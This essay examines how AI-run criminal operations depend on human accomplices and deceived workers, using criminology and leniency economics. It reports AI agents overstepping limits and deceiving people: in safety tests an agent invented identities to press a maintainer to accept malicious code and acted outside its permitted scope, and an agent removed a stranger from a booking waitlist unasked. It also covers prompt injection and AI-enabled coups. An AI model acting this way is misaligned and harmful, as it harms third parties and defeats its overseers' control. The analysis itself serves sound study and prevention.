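# Knowing accomplices and deceived workers as human helpers of illicit AI operations

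## Why an AI operation needs people, and how much they may know

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Criminals have begun to use agents to run parts of their schemes, and agents have sometimes broken rules without their users asking them to. An AI operation is an illegal scheme that an AI system largely plans or runs, either for a human user or against its users' wishes. Such a scheme often still needs people for part of the work. Some are knowing accomplices, who understand that the purpose is illegal. Others are deceived workers, who do a task without knowing its illegal purpose. An accomplice can betray the operation or extort money from it. A deceived worker has little to betray, but may notice something odd and report it, or may do the job badly. Economists,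 criminologists and lawyers studied both kinds of helper long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned still applies.

### The steps that software cannot take alone

Because software has no body, an AI operation needs people to drive a car, move an object or meet someone face to face. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Krook (2026) argues that an agent can hire people for these tasks through ordinary online labour platforms. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how agents can also hire through a programming interface on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents that need physical work done.

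An agent has no legal identity either, so it cannot open a bank account in its own name or serve as a company's director. Krook points out that a user has to give it card details or a login before it can pay anyone on a labour platform. Criminal proceeds also have to pass through accounts that belong to somebody. Money mules move criminal money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. Recruiters ask them to open accounts in their own names or in the name of a business they have created, according to *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). FDIC-OIG, the inspector general's office of the US agency that insures bank deposits, has warned that some fraudsters also send couriers to collect cash or gold from victims in person. Cryptocurrency has not removed the need for names. In 2021 IC3 described recruiters who had mules open cryptocurrency accounts and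 wallets, or hand over copies of their personal information.

Other steps need one particular person's consent. In July 2026 an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press for approval. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

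People also remain in charge of most criminal uses of AI. The security experts quoted in The National's *AI agents are helping criminals to commit cyber crimes more cheaply* (2026) say humans still set the goals, oversee the attacks and control the collection of stolen money, and may have to step in when a target grows suspicious.

An investigation can start with any of these people. A mule's account carries the mule's real name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* page reports that agencies took action against about 4,750 suspected mules during a ten-week campaign in 2021. Such action ranges from a letter or an interview to prosecution, so the figure indicates how easily police can reach mules, but very little about how many schemes ended as a result. Mules also hold evidence, and IC3 advises anyone who suspects they have become one to keep receipts, contact details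 and messages for the police.

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. Suppose that each helper has an independent chance *p* of leading somebody to the operation. With *n* helpers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent (an invented figure), the chance is about 18 per cent with ten helpers and about 45 per cent with thirty. Real helpers are not independent, since one arrest may lead police to the next person or frighten the rest into silence, but adding helpers still increases the risk. An operation can also be discovered by other means. The maintainer stopped the malicious code, but AISI's own security monitoring alerted it by flagging data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

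### The limit that many helpers set

Political scientists have made the same argument about far larger crimes. A person who wants to seize a state needs soldiers, officials and the people who keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) restates the point, citing Milan Svolik (2012) on the support that autocrats must win from groups such as the military, and Naunihal Singh (2014) on soldiers who refuse to join coups. It adds that corporate whistleblowers make it harder for a company to misbehave without punishment. On this view, a leader can attempt only what enough people will go along with, even when nobody enforces the law.

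Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers, civil servants and engineers. That person would no longer have to persuade anyone to help, and a secret weapons programme would have no staff to expose it. They say this would require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that some of the danger arises only once governments and armies have deployed it.

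The need for helpers has always limited wrongdoers less than the argument can suggest. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as *AI-Enabled Coups* also notes. The need for helpers restrains a wrongdoer more when helpers are hard to replace and when they understand what they are helping with. Someone who believes he is processing refunds for an employer has no reason to refuse on principle. Wrongdoers have always been able to get around the limit by deceiving helpers, and AI probably makes this easier, since an agent can keep up many conversations at once and remember what it has told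 each person.

For ordinary crime, the limit has weakened unevenly. Premchand Kurup, a security executive, told The National that work which once took expertise, time and a team now takes fewer resources. AI mostly replaces the planners, programmers and writers, who in a human gang would have known a good deal about the scheme. Couriers and account holders are still needed, but they can do their jobs knowing much less. If that pattern continues, an AI operation will have fewer insiders than a human gang of the same reach, and a larger share of its helpers will be people who might not know what they are part of. This is an inference from what AI can now do, and nobody appears to have measured it.

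### Who is running the operation

How much a helper can reveal depends on who runs the operation. The best-documented operator is a human criminal who uses AI. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm NorForge, which found more than 20 exposed control panels for AI hacking tools that it judged likely to be connected to malicious activity. In one such system, called Cairn, the user supplies a target and an objective, and the software coordinates agents that look for weaknesses and try to break in. Reuters identified the manufacturers Deere and Cummins among the companies whose websites were targets. In an earlier case, the AI company Anthropic reported that one attacker had used its coding tool in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, with some demands above $500,000. These observed crimes involved computer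 work under human direction, but Krook expects that an AI agent will soon assemble a crew of hired people.

An agent may also exceed its instructions and commit an illegal act its user never wanted. This has happened, mostly in tests. AISI ran its cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted outside the permitted scope against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditions were unusual in that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and left internet access open. In a number of runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI does not yet know how far the agent treated the setting as fictional.

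Four other incidents that Anthropic assessed are harder to classify. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An agent that acts on a real system under those instructions has not clearly exceeded them.

At least one small case has come from ordinary use. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an Australian user, fourth on a waiting list, who asked his agent whether he could move up. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and removed the person in first place. He had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it. This is far from a full criminal enterprise, which Krook illustrates with a hypothetical: a user asks an agent to make a lot of money and returns to find that it has started a pyramid scheme and hired people to set up a company for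 it.

Hijacking by an outsider is the least documented route. Researchers worry most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Krook lists it as one way an agent could come to commit a crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports a similar case. Researchers at the security firm Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an attack agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using AI models that belonged to strangers. The attackers used their own agent and stole the computing power for it, rather than turning somebody else's agent against its owner. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the instructions show only what the agent was designed to do. In the AISI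 tests, an agent also planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up. These cases make hijacking a practical concern, but the claim that an outsider could use a hijacked agent to hire people is still only theoretical.

This difference affects what a helper can expose. An accomplice may be able to name a human criminal who is in charge, but there may be no guilty person to name if an agent has exceeded its instructions. In that case, the user whose card pays the helpers is in a sense deceived too. He is also well placed to stop the operation, because the charges appear on his statement. The owner of a hijacked agent is in much the same position.

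### From deceived to fully informed

"Knowing" and "deceived" are the ends of a scale, and many helpers fall between them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) sorts money mules by what it calls complicity. Its system is a useful model because it includes a category for people in the middle.

| What the person knows | FBI label | Typical conduct, as the FBI describes it |
|---|---|---|
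| Nothing of the crime (deceived) | Unwitting | Receives and forwards money in the belief that this helps a romantic partner or an employer |
| Enough to suspect, and avoids learning more (wilfully blind) | Witting | Ignores warning signs, and may go on opening accounts after bank staff have given a warning |
| The illegal purpose (fully informed) | Complicit | May open accounts in order to receive illicit funds, advertise as a mule and recruit others |

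FDIC-OIG uses "witting" in its everyday sense of knowing, for mules whom criminals recruit openly. The FBI uses it only for the wilfully blind and calls the fully informed "complicit". The two agencies' counts of "witting" mules are therefore not comparable.

The FBI's scheme has no label for mere suspicion, though it is probably the most important point on the scale. A person who starts to wonder about a task can ask a question, stop, report it or carry on. Those who carry on and deliberately avoid finding out become wilfully blind, and IC3 states that witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. A U.S. Department of Justice booklet describes a "complicity spectrum" with a different motive at each stage. Unwitting mules trust that the romance or the job is real, while witting mules are motivated by financial gain or a reluctance to acknowledge their role.

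When an operation recruits helpers, it therefore cannot fix how much they will know later. A deceived worker learns more from the work itself, from the news or from a bank clerk, whether or not the operation wants him to. The law also distinguishes between helpers partly by what they know. Someone who lacks the guilty knowledge that a crime requires may be an "innocent agent", whose act the law attributes to whoever used him, but deliberate ignorance may count as knowledge.

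### Exposure and completion rate

Sets of helpers can be compared by exposure and completion rate. Exposure is the chance that an operation is discovered, weighted by how much of it the discovery reveals. Completion rate is the share of assigned tasks that helpers do as specified.

The first definition weights the chance that each helper *i* leads to a discovery, *pᵢ*, by the share of the operation that would then come to light, *rᵢ*. When the chances are small and the revelations do not overlap, exposure is roughly the sum of *pᵢrᵢ* over all helpers. Suppose an accomplice knows the whole scheme and has a 2 per cent chance of informing. He contributes 0.02. A deceived worker might have a 10 per cent chance of causing a discovery but reveal only a twentieth of the scheme, which gives 0.005. On these invented numbers, the deceived worker is the smaller danger. But if the operation has to split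 the accomplice's job among ten deceived workers, they contribute 0.05 in total, which is more than the accomplice did.

Discovering a helper can also reveal more than the helper knew. A courier who knows nothing about the scheme still has a phone full of messages, and a bank can trace a payment well past the person who forwarded it. Compartmentalization, the practice of giving each participant only the information their task requires, limits what people can tell the police much more than it limits what investigators can learn from records.

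Helpers are more likely to complete a task if they know what it is for, because they can see which details matter and adapt when circumstances change. A deceived worker has only the instructions, which leave out the real purpose. But the more useful information helpers have, the more they can trade to the police for a lighter sentence or use to blackmail the operation. Deceived workers, on the other hand, have no guilt to hide, so they have less reason to stay quiet when something looks wrong.

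The wilfully blind worker knows too little to betray much and has too much at stake to go to the police, but he still may not suit an operation best. According to the FBI, bank staff may already have warned him, and if they have, someone outside the operation has noticed what he is doing.

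## How knowing accomplices bring an operation to the authorities

A knowing accomplice can expose an operation by going to the police unprompted or by talking carelessly to someone who reports it. He may also have been working for the police already when the operation hired him. If police arrest him, he may trade what he knows for a lighter sentence, which is probably the most important route.

### Informing and careless talk

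*Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) reports that members of the Italian mafias rarely offered to cooperate before they were under investigation. An accomplice whom nobody suspects has little reason to come forward, because he would give up his income, admit a crime and perhaps suffer revenge, all to reduce a punishment he may never face.

The philosopher Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, lists moral outrage among the things that lead conspirators to expose a plot, along with carelessness with evidence, book deals and plea deals. Outrage seems most likely when an accomplice discovers that the operation is worse than what he agreed to. For example, a man who was willing to move stolen money may feel differently when he learns whose savings it was.

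Careless talk is harder to assess, because it does damage only if the listener acts on it. Another philosopher, Brian Keeley, thought it impossible that every member of a government agency could keep a terrible secret even from lovers and relatives. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that nobody knows how many such secrets people share in private, and that a secret may go no further than the first listener. Even a public confession may change little. Hagen mentions Lloyd Jowers, who said he had played a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King. A jury in a civil case agreed, but the government dismissed the story. (Hagen does not claim that Jowers was telling the truth.)

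An accomplice in an AI operation probably has better proof than Jowers had, because the accomplice received instructions by message and pay through an account. A friend who doubts the story can check those records on the accomplice's phone.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify unprompted leaks, deliberate or accidental, to find out whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret for decades.

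If each of *N* conspirators has a chance *p* of leaking the secret in any one year, the chance of at least one leak that year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula that gives the risk from several independent helpers. Grimes treats leaks as independent events that arrive at the average rate φ, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then

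L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt).

To estimate *p*, he took three American scandals that a whistleblower had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

| Scandal and whistleblower | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (Edward Snowden) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
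| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis (Peter Buxtun) | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI (Frederic Whitehurst) | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate so that the estimate would favour the conspirators. Even at that rate, a group must have no more than about 2,500 members to keep its chance of exposure under 5 per cent over five years, and no more than about 1,250 over ten.

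Criminal crews are far smaller. For ten accomplices over five years, Grimes's formula puts the chance of an unprompted leak at about 0.02 per cent at the lowest rate and 1.2 per cent at the highest. These figures may understate the risk, because the rates come from salaried employees of government agencies, who had no criminal proceeds to quarrel over. Grimes also notes that some small conspiracies, such as Watergate, came out quickly. Ross points out that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

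The mathematics also needed repair. In the original paper, Grimes kept multiplying φ by *t* even when the number of conspirators changed over time. For a group of 5,000 whose members gradually die, this produced a chance of exposure that rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. That cannot be right, since a secret that is out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral that adds up the risk year by year:

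L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds).

Grimes argued that his conclusions stood because his main results assumed a constant number of conspirators. A reader signing as mjrobbins (2016) objected on the journal's website that the conclusions stood only because Grimes had tested the model on too few kinds of conspiracy. None of those he examined would have lasted long enough for conspirators' deaths to matter. Grimes kept the integral in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

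The corrected formula still treats φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, as a number of leaks per year, which has no such limit. The chance of exposure therefore takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent, however many people are involved. This is why the results for the largest imagined conspiracies fall between 3.15 and 3.70 years. If Grimes had counted in months, the minimum would have been three months. The problem disappears for small groups, because φ is then very close to *Np*.

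A more serious objection is that Grimes fitted the model only to conspiracies that somebody exposed. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that the share of conspiracies that fail is unknowable, since nobody can count the ones still secret. If nine similar programmes had stayed hidden for every one that came out, the true leak rate would be about a tenth of the estimate. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may inflate the rate, but replies that his headcounts lower it. He counted all the staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 did, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the model is a poor guide to how often a paid accomplice will talk.

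Hagen also distinguishes exposure from failure, because many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. An accomplice to fraud who confesses six months after the money is gone may help the police make arrests, but he has not prevented the crime.

### Undercover officers and informants

Police can send an officer to pose as an accomplice, or recruit an informant who already has the operation's trust, without waiting for a real accomplice to change his mind. An undercover officer needs no leniency, has no guilt to hide, and can save evidence starting with the first message.

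How easily an outsider can get into a group depends on how it recruits. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, recruits from families related by blood. Acconcia and colleagues, citing the criminologist Letizia Paoli, describe the resulting cohesion as a major obstacle to investigators. If an AI hires through ordinary labour platforms, as Krook expects, it will be hiring strangers, and an undercover officer can apply as easily as anyone else. The AI could search an applicant's public history faster than a human gang could, but it has no relatives or childhood friends to vouch for the applicant.

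Recruiting knowing accomplices creates another risk, because the operation has to reveal at least part of its purpose before anyone agrees to help. If one person in four says yes, the operation has to approach forty people to hire ten accomplices, and the thirty who refuse learn that somebody is planning a crime. Those thirty have done nothing wrong and have no share of the proceeds to lose. An operation that deceives its workers reveals much less to the people who turn it down.

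### Arrest and the offer of a deal

Once police have arrested an accomplice, he can no longer avoid suspicion by staying silent, and he may have information to trade. A leniency programme reduces the punishment of offenders who inform on the others. Economists often explain its effect with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose police hold two accomplices, A and B, in separate rooms. The table gives the years in prison each would serve, using invented numbers.

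| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 2, B 2 | A 8, B 1 |
| **A informs** | A 1, B 8 | A 5, B 5 |

If B keeps quiet, A serves one year by informing and two by keeping quiet. If B informs, A serves five years by informing and eight by keeping quiet. The same is true for B, so each does better to inform whatever the other does. Both inform and serve five years each, although each would have served two if both had kept quiet.

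Loyalty and fear can change this result. Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti (2018), in *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency*, assume that a criminal who informs on a silent partner suffers an additional penalty, either because he breaks a code he believes in or because the group punishes him. Suppose this penalty is as bad as three more years in prison. Informing on a silent partner is now as bad for A as four years in prison, while silence gets him two. A will keep quiet if he is sure that B will too.

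But A cannot be sure what B will do. With these numbers, he should inform if he thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will. Separating suspects therefore helps the police even when both men would prefer to be loyal, because each has to guess the other's choice. When Acconcia and colleagues extend their model to two subordinates, they find that members of a larger group are more willing to talk for this reason.

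Their main model has one boss and one subordinate, and it gives a simple rule for when the subordinate talks. Let *S* be his sentence, *a* the share of it that the programme waives, *q* his chance of conviction if he says nothing, *L* the harm he expects from retaliation, and *T* the personal cost of standing trial. Informing costs him (1 − *a*)*S* + *L*, while silence costs him *qS* + *T*. He informs when

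T > (1 − a − q)S + L.

Knowing accomplices are more likely to report an operation when the terms of leniency are more generous, when they are protected from revenge, and when they are more likely to be convicted. Leniency therefore works badly where courts are weak or officials are corrupt, because an accomplice who expects an acquittal has no reason to bargain.

### Whether leniency makes crime more profitable

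An accomplice also thinks about leniency before he joins. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of arrest and regards the likely punishment as equivalent to losing €100,000. He will want at least €10,000 to take that risk. If he knows he can halve the punishment by informing, €5,000 is enough. The operation saves €5,000 on every accomplice it hires, and some crimes that were too expensive become worth committing.

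But leniency for subordinates who testify also puts the boss in more danger. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of arrest, his sentence would be as bad as losing €1 million, and a subordinate's testimony raises his chance of conviction after an arrest from 20 to 60 per cent. His expected loss then grows by €40,000 (10 per cent of 40 per cent of €1 million). On these invented numbers leniency still deters crime, but it might not if the boss faced a lighter sentence or the testimony were weaker.

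Acconcia and colleagues reply that some leniency is always worth having in their model. If terms that are just too harsh to tempt anybody are improved slightly, a few accomplices talk, which raises the risk to the boss. These few were almost indifferent between talking and silence, so they gain very little from the deal and will not work for noticeably lower pay. The boss's saving on wages becomes important only when the terms are much better than they need to be. The model therefore supports leniency but limits how generous it should be. The limit is higher for groups with strong internal loyalty, where it can even be right to pay informants a reward on top of a full amnesty.

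In *Organized Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency*, Piccolo and Immordino (2014) show how leniency for informants can lower the pay that accomplices accept. In their model, the state cannot tell in advance how much an informant knows, so it offers everyone the same terms. Accomplices with strong evidence gain most, because their testimony is more likely to put the boss in prison, where he is less able to take revenge. They anticipate this advantage and accept lower pay to join. To limit the effect, Piccolo and Immordino would set terms that attract only accomplices with good evidence, even though this turns away some who know something useful. If the group is too able to retaliate, it can be best to have no leniency programme at all. If the boss faces a heavier sentence, the terms can be less restrictive, because each informant then does more to deter him.

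These results about incentives in simplified gangs depend on accomplices knowing the terms of leniency and bargaining over pay accordingly. A mafia member may well do this, but someone who answers an online advertisement to move money probably has only a vague idea of what a prosecutor would offer him, so the effect on wages is smaller.

### Italy's law of 1991

Italy has tried leniency against organised crime on a large scale. In the late 1960s, when no mafia members testified for the prosecution, one mafia trial of 114 defendants ended in ten convictions, and another, of 64 men from Corleone, ended in none. In 1987, the "Maxi Trial" in Palermo ended with 360 of 474 defendants convicted, and much of the crucial evidence came from two mafia members, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno. In 1991, parliament offered lighter sentences to members who gave useful information, and protection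 to anyone this put in danger. More than a thousand members have since cooperated.

Acconcia and colleagues (journal version, *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, 2014) looked for the effects in police and court statistics. Most crime figures are hard to interpret because a successful law may both reduce crime and increase the share that police discover. Police learn of nearly all murders, however, so the researchers used mafia murders to measure mafia activity. These rose to 719 in 1991 and had fallen to 119 by 2007. The ratio of mafia murders to other intentional murders fell from about a half to a fifth. Mafia murders followed a similar pattern in the four provinces where they were most common, whereas bank robberies increased during the 1990s.

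The timing is striking but does not prove that the law caused the decline in murders. The Mafia's murder of the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992 provoked a wider crackdown, and a count of murders cannot separate the law's effect from the crackdown's.

The evidence on prosecutions is more closely tied to informants. A mafia member who cooperates gives his information to prosecutors, not the police, so prosecutions should rise relative to the crimes police report. Acconcia and colleagues followed this ratio by province from 1993 to 2005, comparing mafia association with ordinary criminal association, a similar offence to which the leniency did not apply. In the four southern regions with the strongest mafias, the ratio grew by 0.116 a year for mafia cases and 0.029 for ordinary ones. But provincial figures begin two years after the law, so the study could not compare the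 periods before and after it. The researchers admit that the state may have put more resources into fighting the mafia at the same time, or that parliament may have acted when many members were already prepared to defect.

They also tested whether accomplices talk more when conviction is likely. In the ten judicial districts with the strongest mafia presence, a rise of ten percentage points in the acquittal rate was associated with about one fewer new informant per district per year between 2000 and 2007. A second method, which used earlier convictions of officials for bribery to isolate changes in how well the courts worked, estimated a drop of about 2.6 informants. Across all 17 districts in the sample, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

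Informants also seem to help convict leaders. Among the three largest mafias, those with more informants per person prosecuted also had more bosses arrested. Three groups are too few to establish much, though, and the 'Ndrangheta fits the authors' account badly. They describe it as so close-knit that few members talk, and it supplied only about a hundred of the 833 people under protection in 2008. But it had more informants relative to the number prosecuted than either the Camorra or the Sicilian Mafia. Its family ties may have done more to keep investigators out than to stop arrested members from informing.

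The Italian experience gives good reason to think that arrested accomplices can help prosecutors win convictions they could not otherwise obtain. The effect of their cooperation on the amount of crime is less certain. Bosses seldom cooperated, even when facing several life sentences.

### When the principal is an AI

In all of these models, leniency deters crime because testimony puts the boss at risk of punishment. If the boss in the earlier example is an AI that no court can punish, the expected loss of €40,000 disappears. The saving of €5,000 on each accomplice remains, so leniency seems only to make accomplices cheaper.

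That conclusion would be too quick, because an informant can damage the operation without convicting anybody.

| What the accomplice can hand over | Who can act on it | What it may achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the accounts he used | Banks and payment companies | Freeze money and identify the account holders |
| His record of payments | Police and banks | Find other helpers and trace the proceeds |
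| His messages with the AI | Police and the company that supplies the AI model | Show the plan and the victims, and perhaps identify the customer account behind it |
| Addresses and logins for servers or websites | Hosting companies | Shut the software down and preserve its records |

A knowing accomplice of an AI may have better evidence than a mafia soldier, even if he knows less. A human boss can give an order in person and leave no record, but an AI has to write, call or pay, and the accomplice may still have a copy of what it sent on his phone. Prosecutors usually have to corroborate what an informant tells them, and these records can help.

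The model can replace the boss's sentence with the operation's losses from a shutdown, namely frozen money and the effort of rebuilding. With the earlier numbers, testimony raises the chance of a shutdown by 4 percentage points for each accomplice, so those losses must exceed €125,000 to outweigh the €5,000 saved on his pay. An operation with large bank balances would lose more than that, but one that can open new accounts and start again the next day would not. This assumes that the AI weighs possible losses when it decides what to do. Even if it doesn't, a shutdown protects the people it would have harmed next.

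Speed matters more in these cases than it did in the Italian Mafia trials. Buscetta's account of how the Sicilian Mafia's leaders governed it remained useful through years of trials, but the details of a payment account may be worthless a week after an arrest, once the operation has moved its money. Police would gain most from an accomplice who cooperates within hours, and a leniency programme for such cases might reward him for money recovered or servers closed, even if his help leads to no convictions.

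The prisoner's dilemma may also be weaker among an AI's accomplices, because it depends on each prisoner being able to incriminate the other. Immordino and colleagues compare partnerships, whose members know a great deal about one another, with hierarchies, whose subordinates know less about the boss. Modest leniency is enough to break up a partnership, but it achieves little against a hierarchy whose subordinates are poorly informed. An AI that deals with each accomplice separately resembles such a hierarchy. Two couriers who have never heard of each other can betray only the AI, and neither needs to fear what the other will say. The dilemma returns if seized records lead from one to the other, or if accomplices have recruited their friends, as the FBI reports that some money mules do.

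When a person is using the AI to commit the crime, as in most criminal uses today, the usual logic of seeking an accomplice's cooperation applies, because there is somebody else to punish. The accomplice may never have met this person or even know that they exist, but payment records can lead investigators to a card, and the AI company's records can lead them to a customer.

A user whose agent has broken the law against his wishes is a better source than any accomplice, because he can hand over the agent's full history. He may be guilty of nothing worse than carelessness, but he may still hesitate to come forward if he expects to take the blame for what his agent did. Piccolo and Immordino consider a related case, in which a guilty boss with a subordinate to give up can also earn leniency by reporting himself. They find that this reduces crime further in some conditions.

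## What keeps a knowing accomplice loyal, and what that loyalty costs

A criminal cannot go to court when an accomplice takes his money and does nothing, and neither can an accomplice whose boss refuses to pay him. Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015) point out in *Conflict and Networks* that this makes trust and the exchange of favours especially important in crime. Criminals have several substitutes for the courts, but most depend on things an AI does not have, and one of the most effective also makes the group easier to uncover.

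### Hold-up and extortion

Suppose an operation offers an accomplice €5,000 for a job that will bring in €15,000, and he puts the cost of his effort and risk at €3,000. Both sides would gain from the deal. But if he works first, the operation can refuse to pay him, and if it pays first, he can take the money and do nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Each side can foresee this, so neither may want to go first, and the job may never happen.

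After the job, the accomplice has something else to sell, which is his silence. Suppose exposure would now cost the operation €60,000 in frozen money and rebuilding, and would cost him the equivalent of €20,000 in punishment. By avoiding exposure they save €80,000 between them. Economists often assume that two equally strong bargainers split such a saving evenly, a solution that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Each side then ends up €40,000 better off than exposure would have left it. For the accomplice that means a gain of €20,000, which the operation has to pay. If *V* is the operation's loss from exposure and *K* is the accomplice's, the price of his silence is

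(V − K) / 2.

The operation made only €10,000 on the job after paying his fee, so it would have done better not to hire him. If the accomplice has more to lose than the operation, the formula gives a negative price, which means the operation can extort money from him.

He may get less than the formula implies, because carrying out his threat would cost him €20,000 and earn him nothing. An operation that believes he will act only in his financial interest can refuse to pay. The greater risk is an accomplice who is angry enough to talk anyway, or who expects a leniency programme to spare him most of the punishment. Even if the operation pays, he still knows just as much and can ask again next month.

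### What criminals use instead of a court

When both sides expect to keep doing business, an accomplice who cheats gives up his future earnings. Suppose he earns €1,000 a week for handling €12,000 of the operation's money. If each week there is a 95 per cent chance that the arrangement will last another week, he can expect 20 weeks' pay, counting the present one. That comes to €20,000, which is more than he would get by stealing the €12,000. If the chance is 90 per cent, he can expect only €10,000 and would gain more by stealing. The prospect of future pay is therefore a weak reason to stay loyal when the police may close the operation at any moment.

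Reputation extends the same logic to people who have not met before. A criminal who cheats one partner may lose others if they hear about it and know whom to blame. Some groups reinforce this with shared codes of silence and revenge, which *Omertà, vendetta y buen desempeño económico de las organizaciones criminales* (March Poquet, 2019) analyses as economic institutions. Silence helps criminal businesses manage the cost of information, revenge helps enforce their agreements, and each code strengthens the other.

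Other substitutes resemble hostages. An article from the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, explains the idea with a British ceremony in which a member of parliament stays at Buckingham Palace as a token hostage until the monarch returns safely. In a criminal group, a member's relatives can serve as hostages, because the group can still reach them if he betrays it. Besides punishing traitors, violence can serve the same purpose by creating evidence. Someone whose associates know that he has committed a violent crime is less likely to betray them, because they can report him.

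The economist Thomas Schelling described a pure form of this bond in 1960. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would promise not to identify him, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe the promise. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Each could then ruin the other, so both could safely keep the bargain.

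Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, distinguish this mutual arrangement from a one-sided one. Some criminal and political organisations require recruits to confess to a crime or commit one before joining, which gives the organisation a hold over the recruits but gives them none over it. This one-sided arrangement is so risky for the person who confesses that the organisation has to offer high rewards.

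Compromising information has some advantages over the other substitutes. It works between people who will deal with each other only once, and it does not require a community that spreads news of cheats. The police or the courts carry out the punishment, so whoever reports the offence loses little. But it works only if the authorities are likely to punish the offence once they hear of it and unlikely to discover it by themselves, because a secret they already know no longer keeps anyone loyal.

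### Evidence from wiretaps and a laboratory

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, compared kinship with shared knowledge of violence in two groups whose phones the Italian police had tapped. One was a clan of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, and the other was a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome in the mid-1990s. They turned the transcripts into networks and examined which pairs of members cooperated most. Their statistical method compared the observed network with randomly reshuffled versions of it, because one person's contacts are not independent of each other.

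Members who had shared information about violent acts were in contact more often. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) reports that shared knowledge of violence predicted cooperation better than kinship did in both groups studied, even in the Camorra clan, where one might have expected family to matter most. The article concludes that criminals use kinship because they lack something better, and will replace it when they find a more reliable way to bind each other.

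The result fits the hostage theory, but frequent cooperation could also lead to shared secrets, because two men who work together every day have more chances to discuss a beating than two who rarely speak. Telephone contact is also an imperfect measure of loyalty, and two groups are a small sample. The comparison with kinship is more informative than the association alone, since relatives also have plenty of chances to talk.

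A laboratory experiment can establish which way causation runs, though it is less realistic. Gambetta and Przepiorka recruited 186 students at the University of Bologna for a game about a joint venture. If either player stays out, each gets €4.50. If both enter, a coin toss decides who holds the proceeds. The holder can share them, in which case each player gets €6.50, or keep them, in which case the holder gets €8.50 and the other player loses €1. Two players who both expect the holder to cheat would average only €3.75 each by entering, so they should stay out.

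After the students had played eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In some of the later sessions, a player who knew that his partner was a hawk could impose a €4 penalty on him at a cost of 50 cents to himself. The penalty cut a cheat's takings from €8.50 to €4.50, less than he would have got by sharing. In the final part, the players could choose whether to reveal their labels. Hawks who did so enabled their partners to penalise them, and two such hawks who met could each threaten to impose the penalty only if the other did.

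Even in this artificial setting, the students understood the advantage of revealing compromising information and used it to cooperate. That is good evidence that the mechanism can work between strangers. It is weaker evidence of how often the mechanism works between criminals, because the students risked only a few euros and a penalty was certain whenever a partner chose to impose it. In a real crime, someone who reports a partner also draws attention to himself. A leniency programme may reduce that risk, which can help a group as well as harm it. Gambetta and Przepiorka cite an experiment on price-fixing cartels, by Bigoni and colleagues (2015), in which members used the option of reporting to the authorities to discipline those who broke the agreement.

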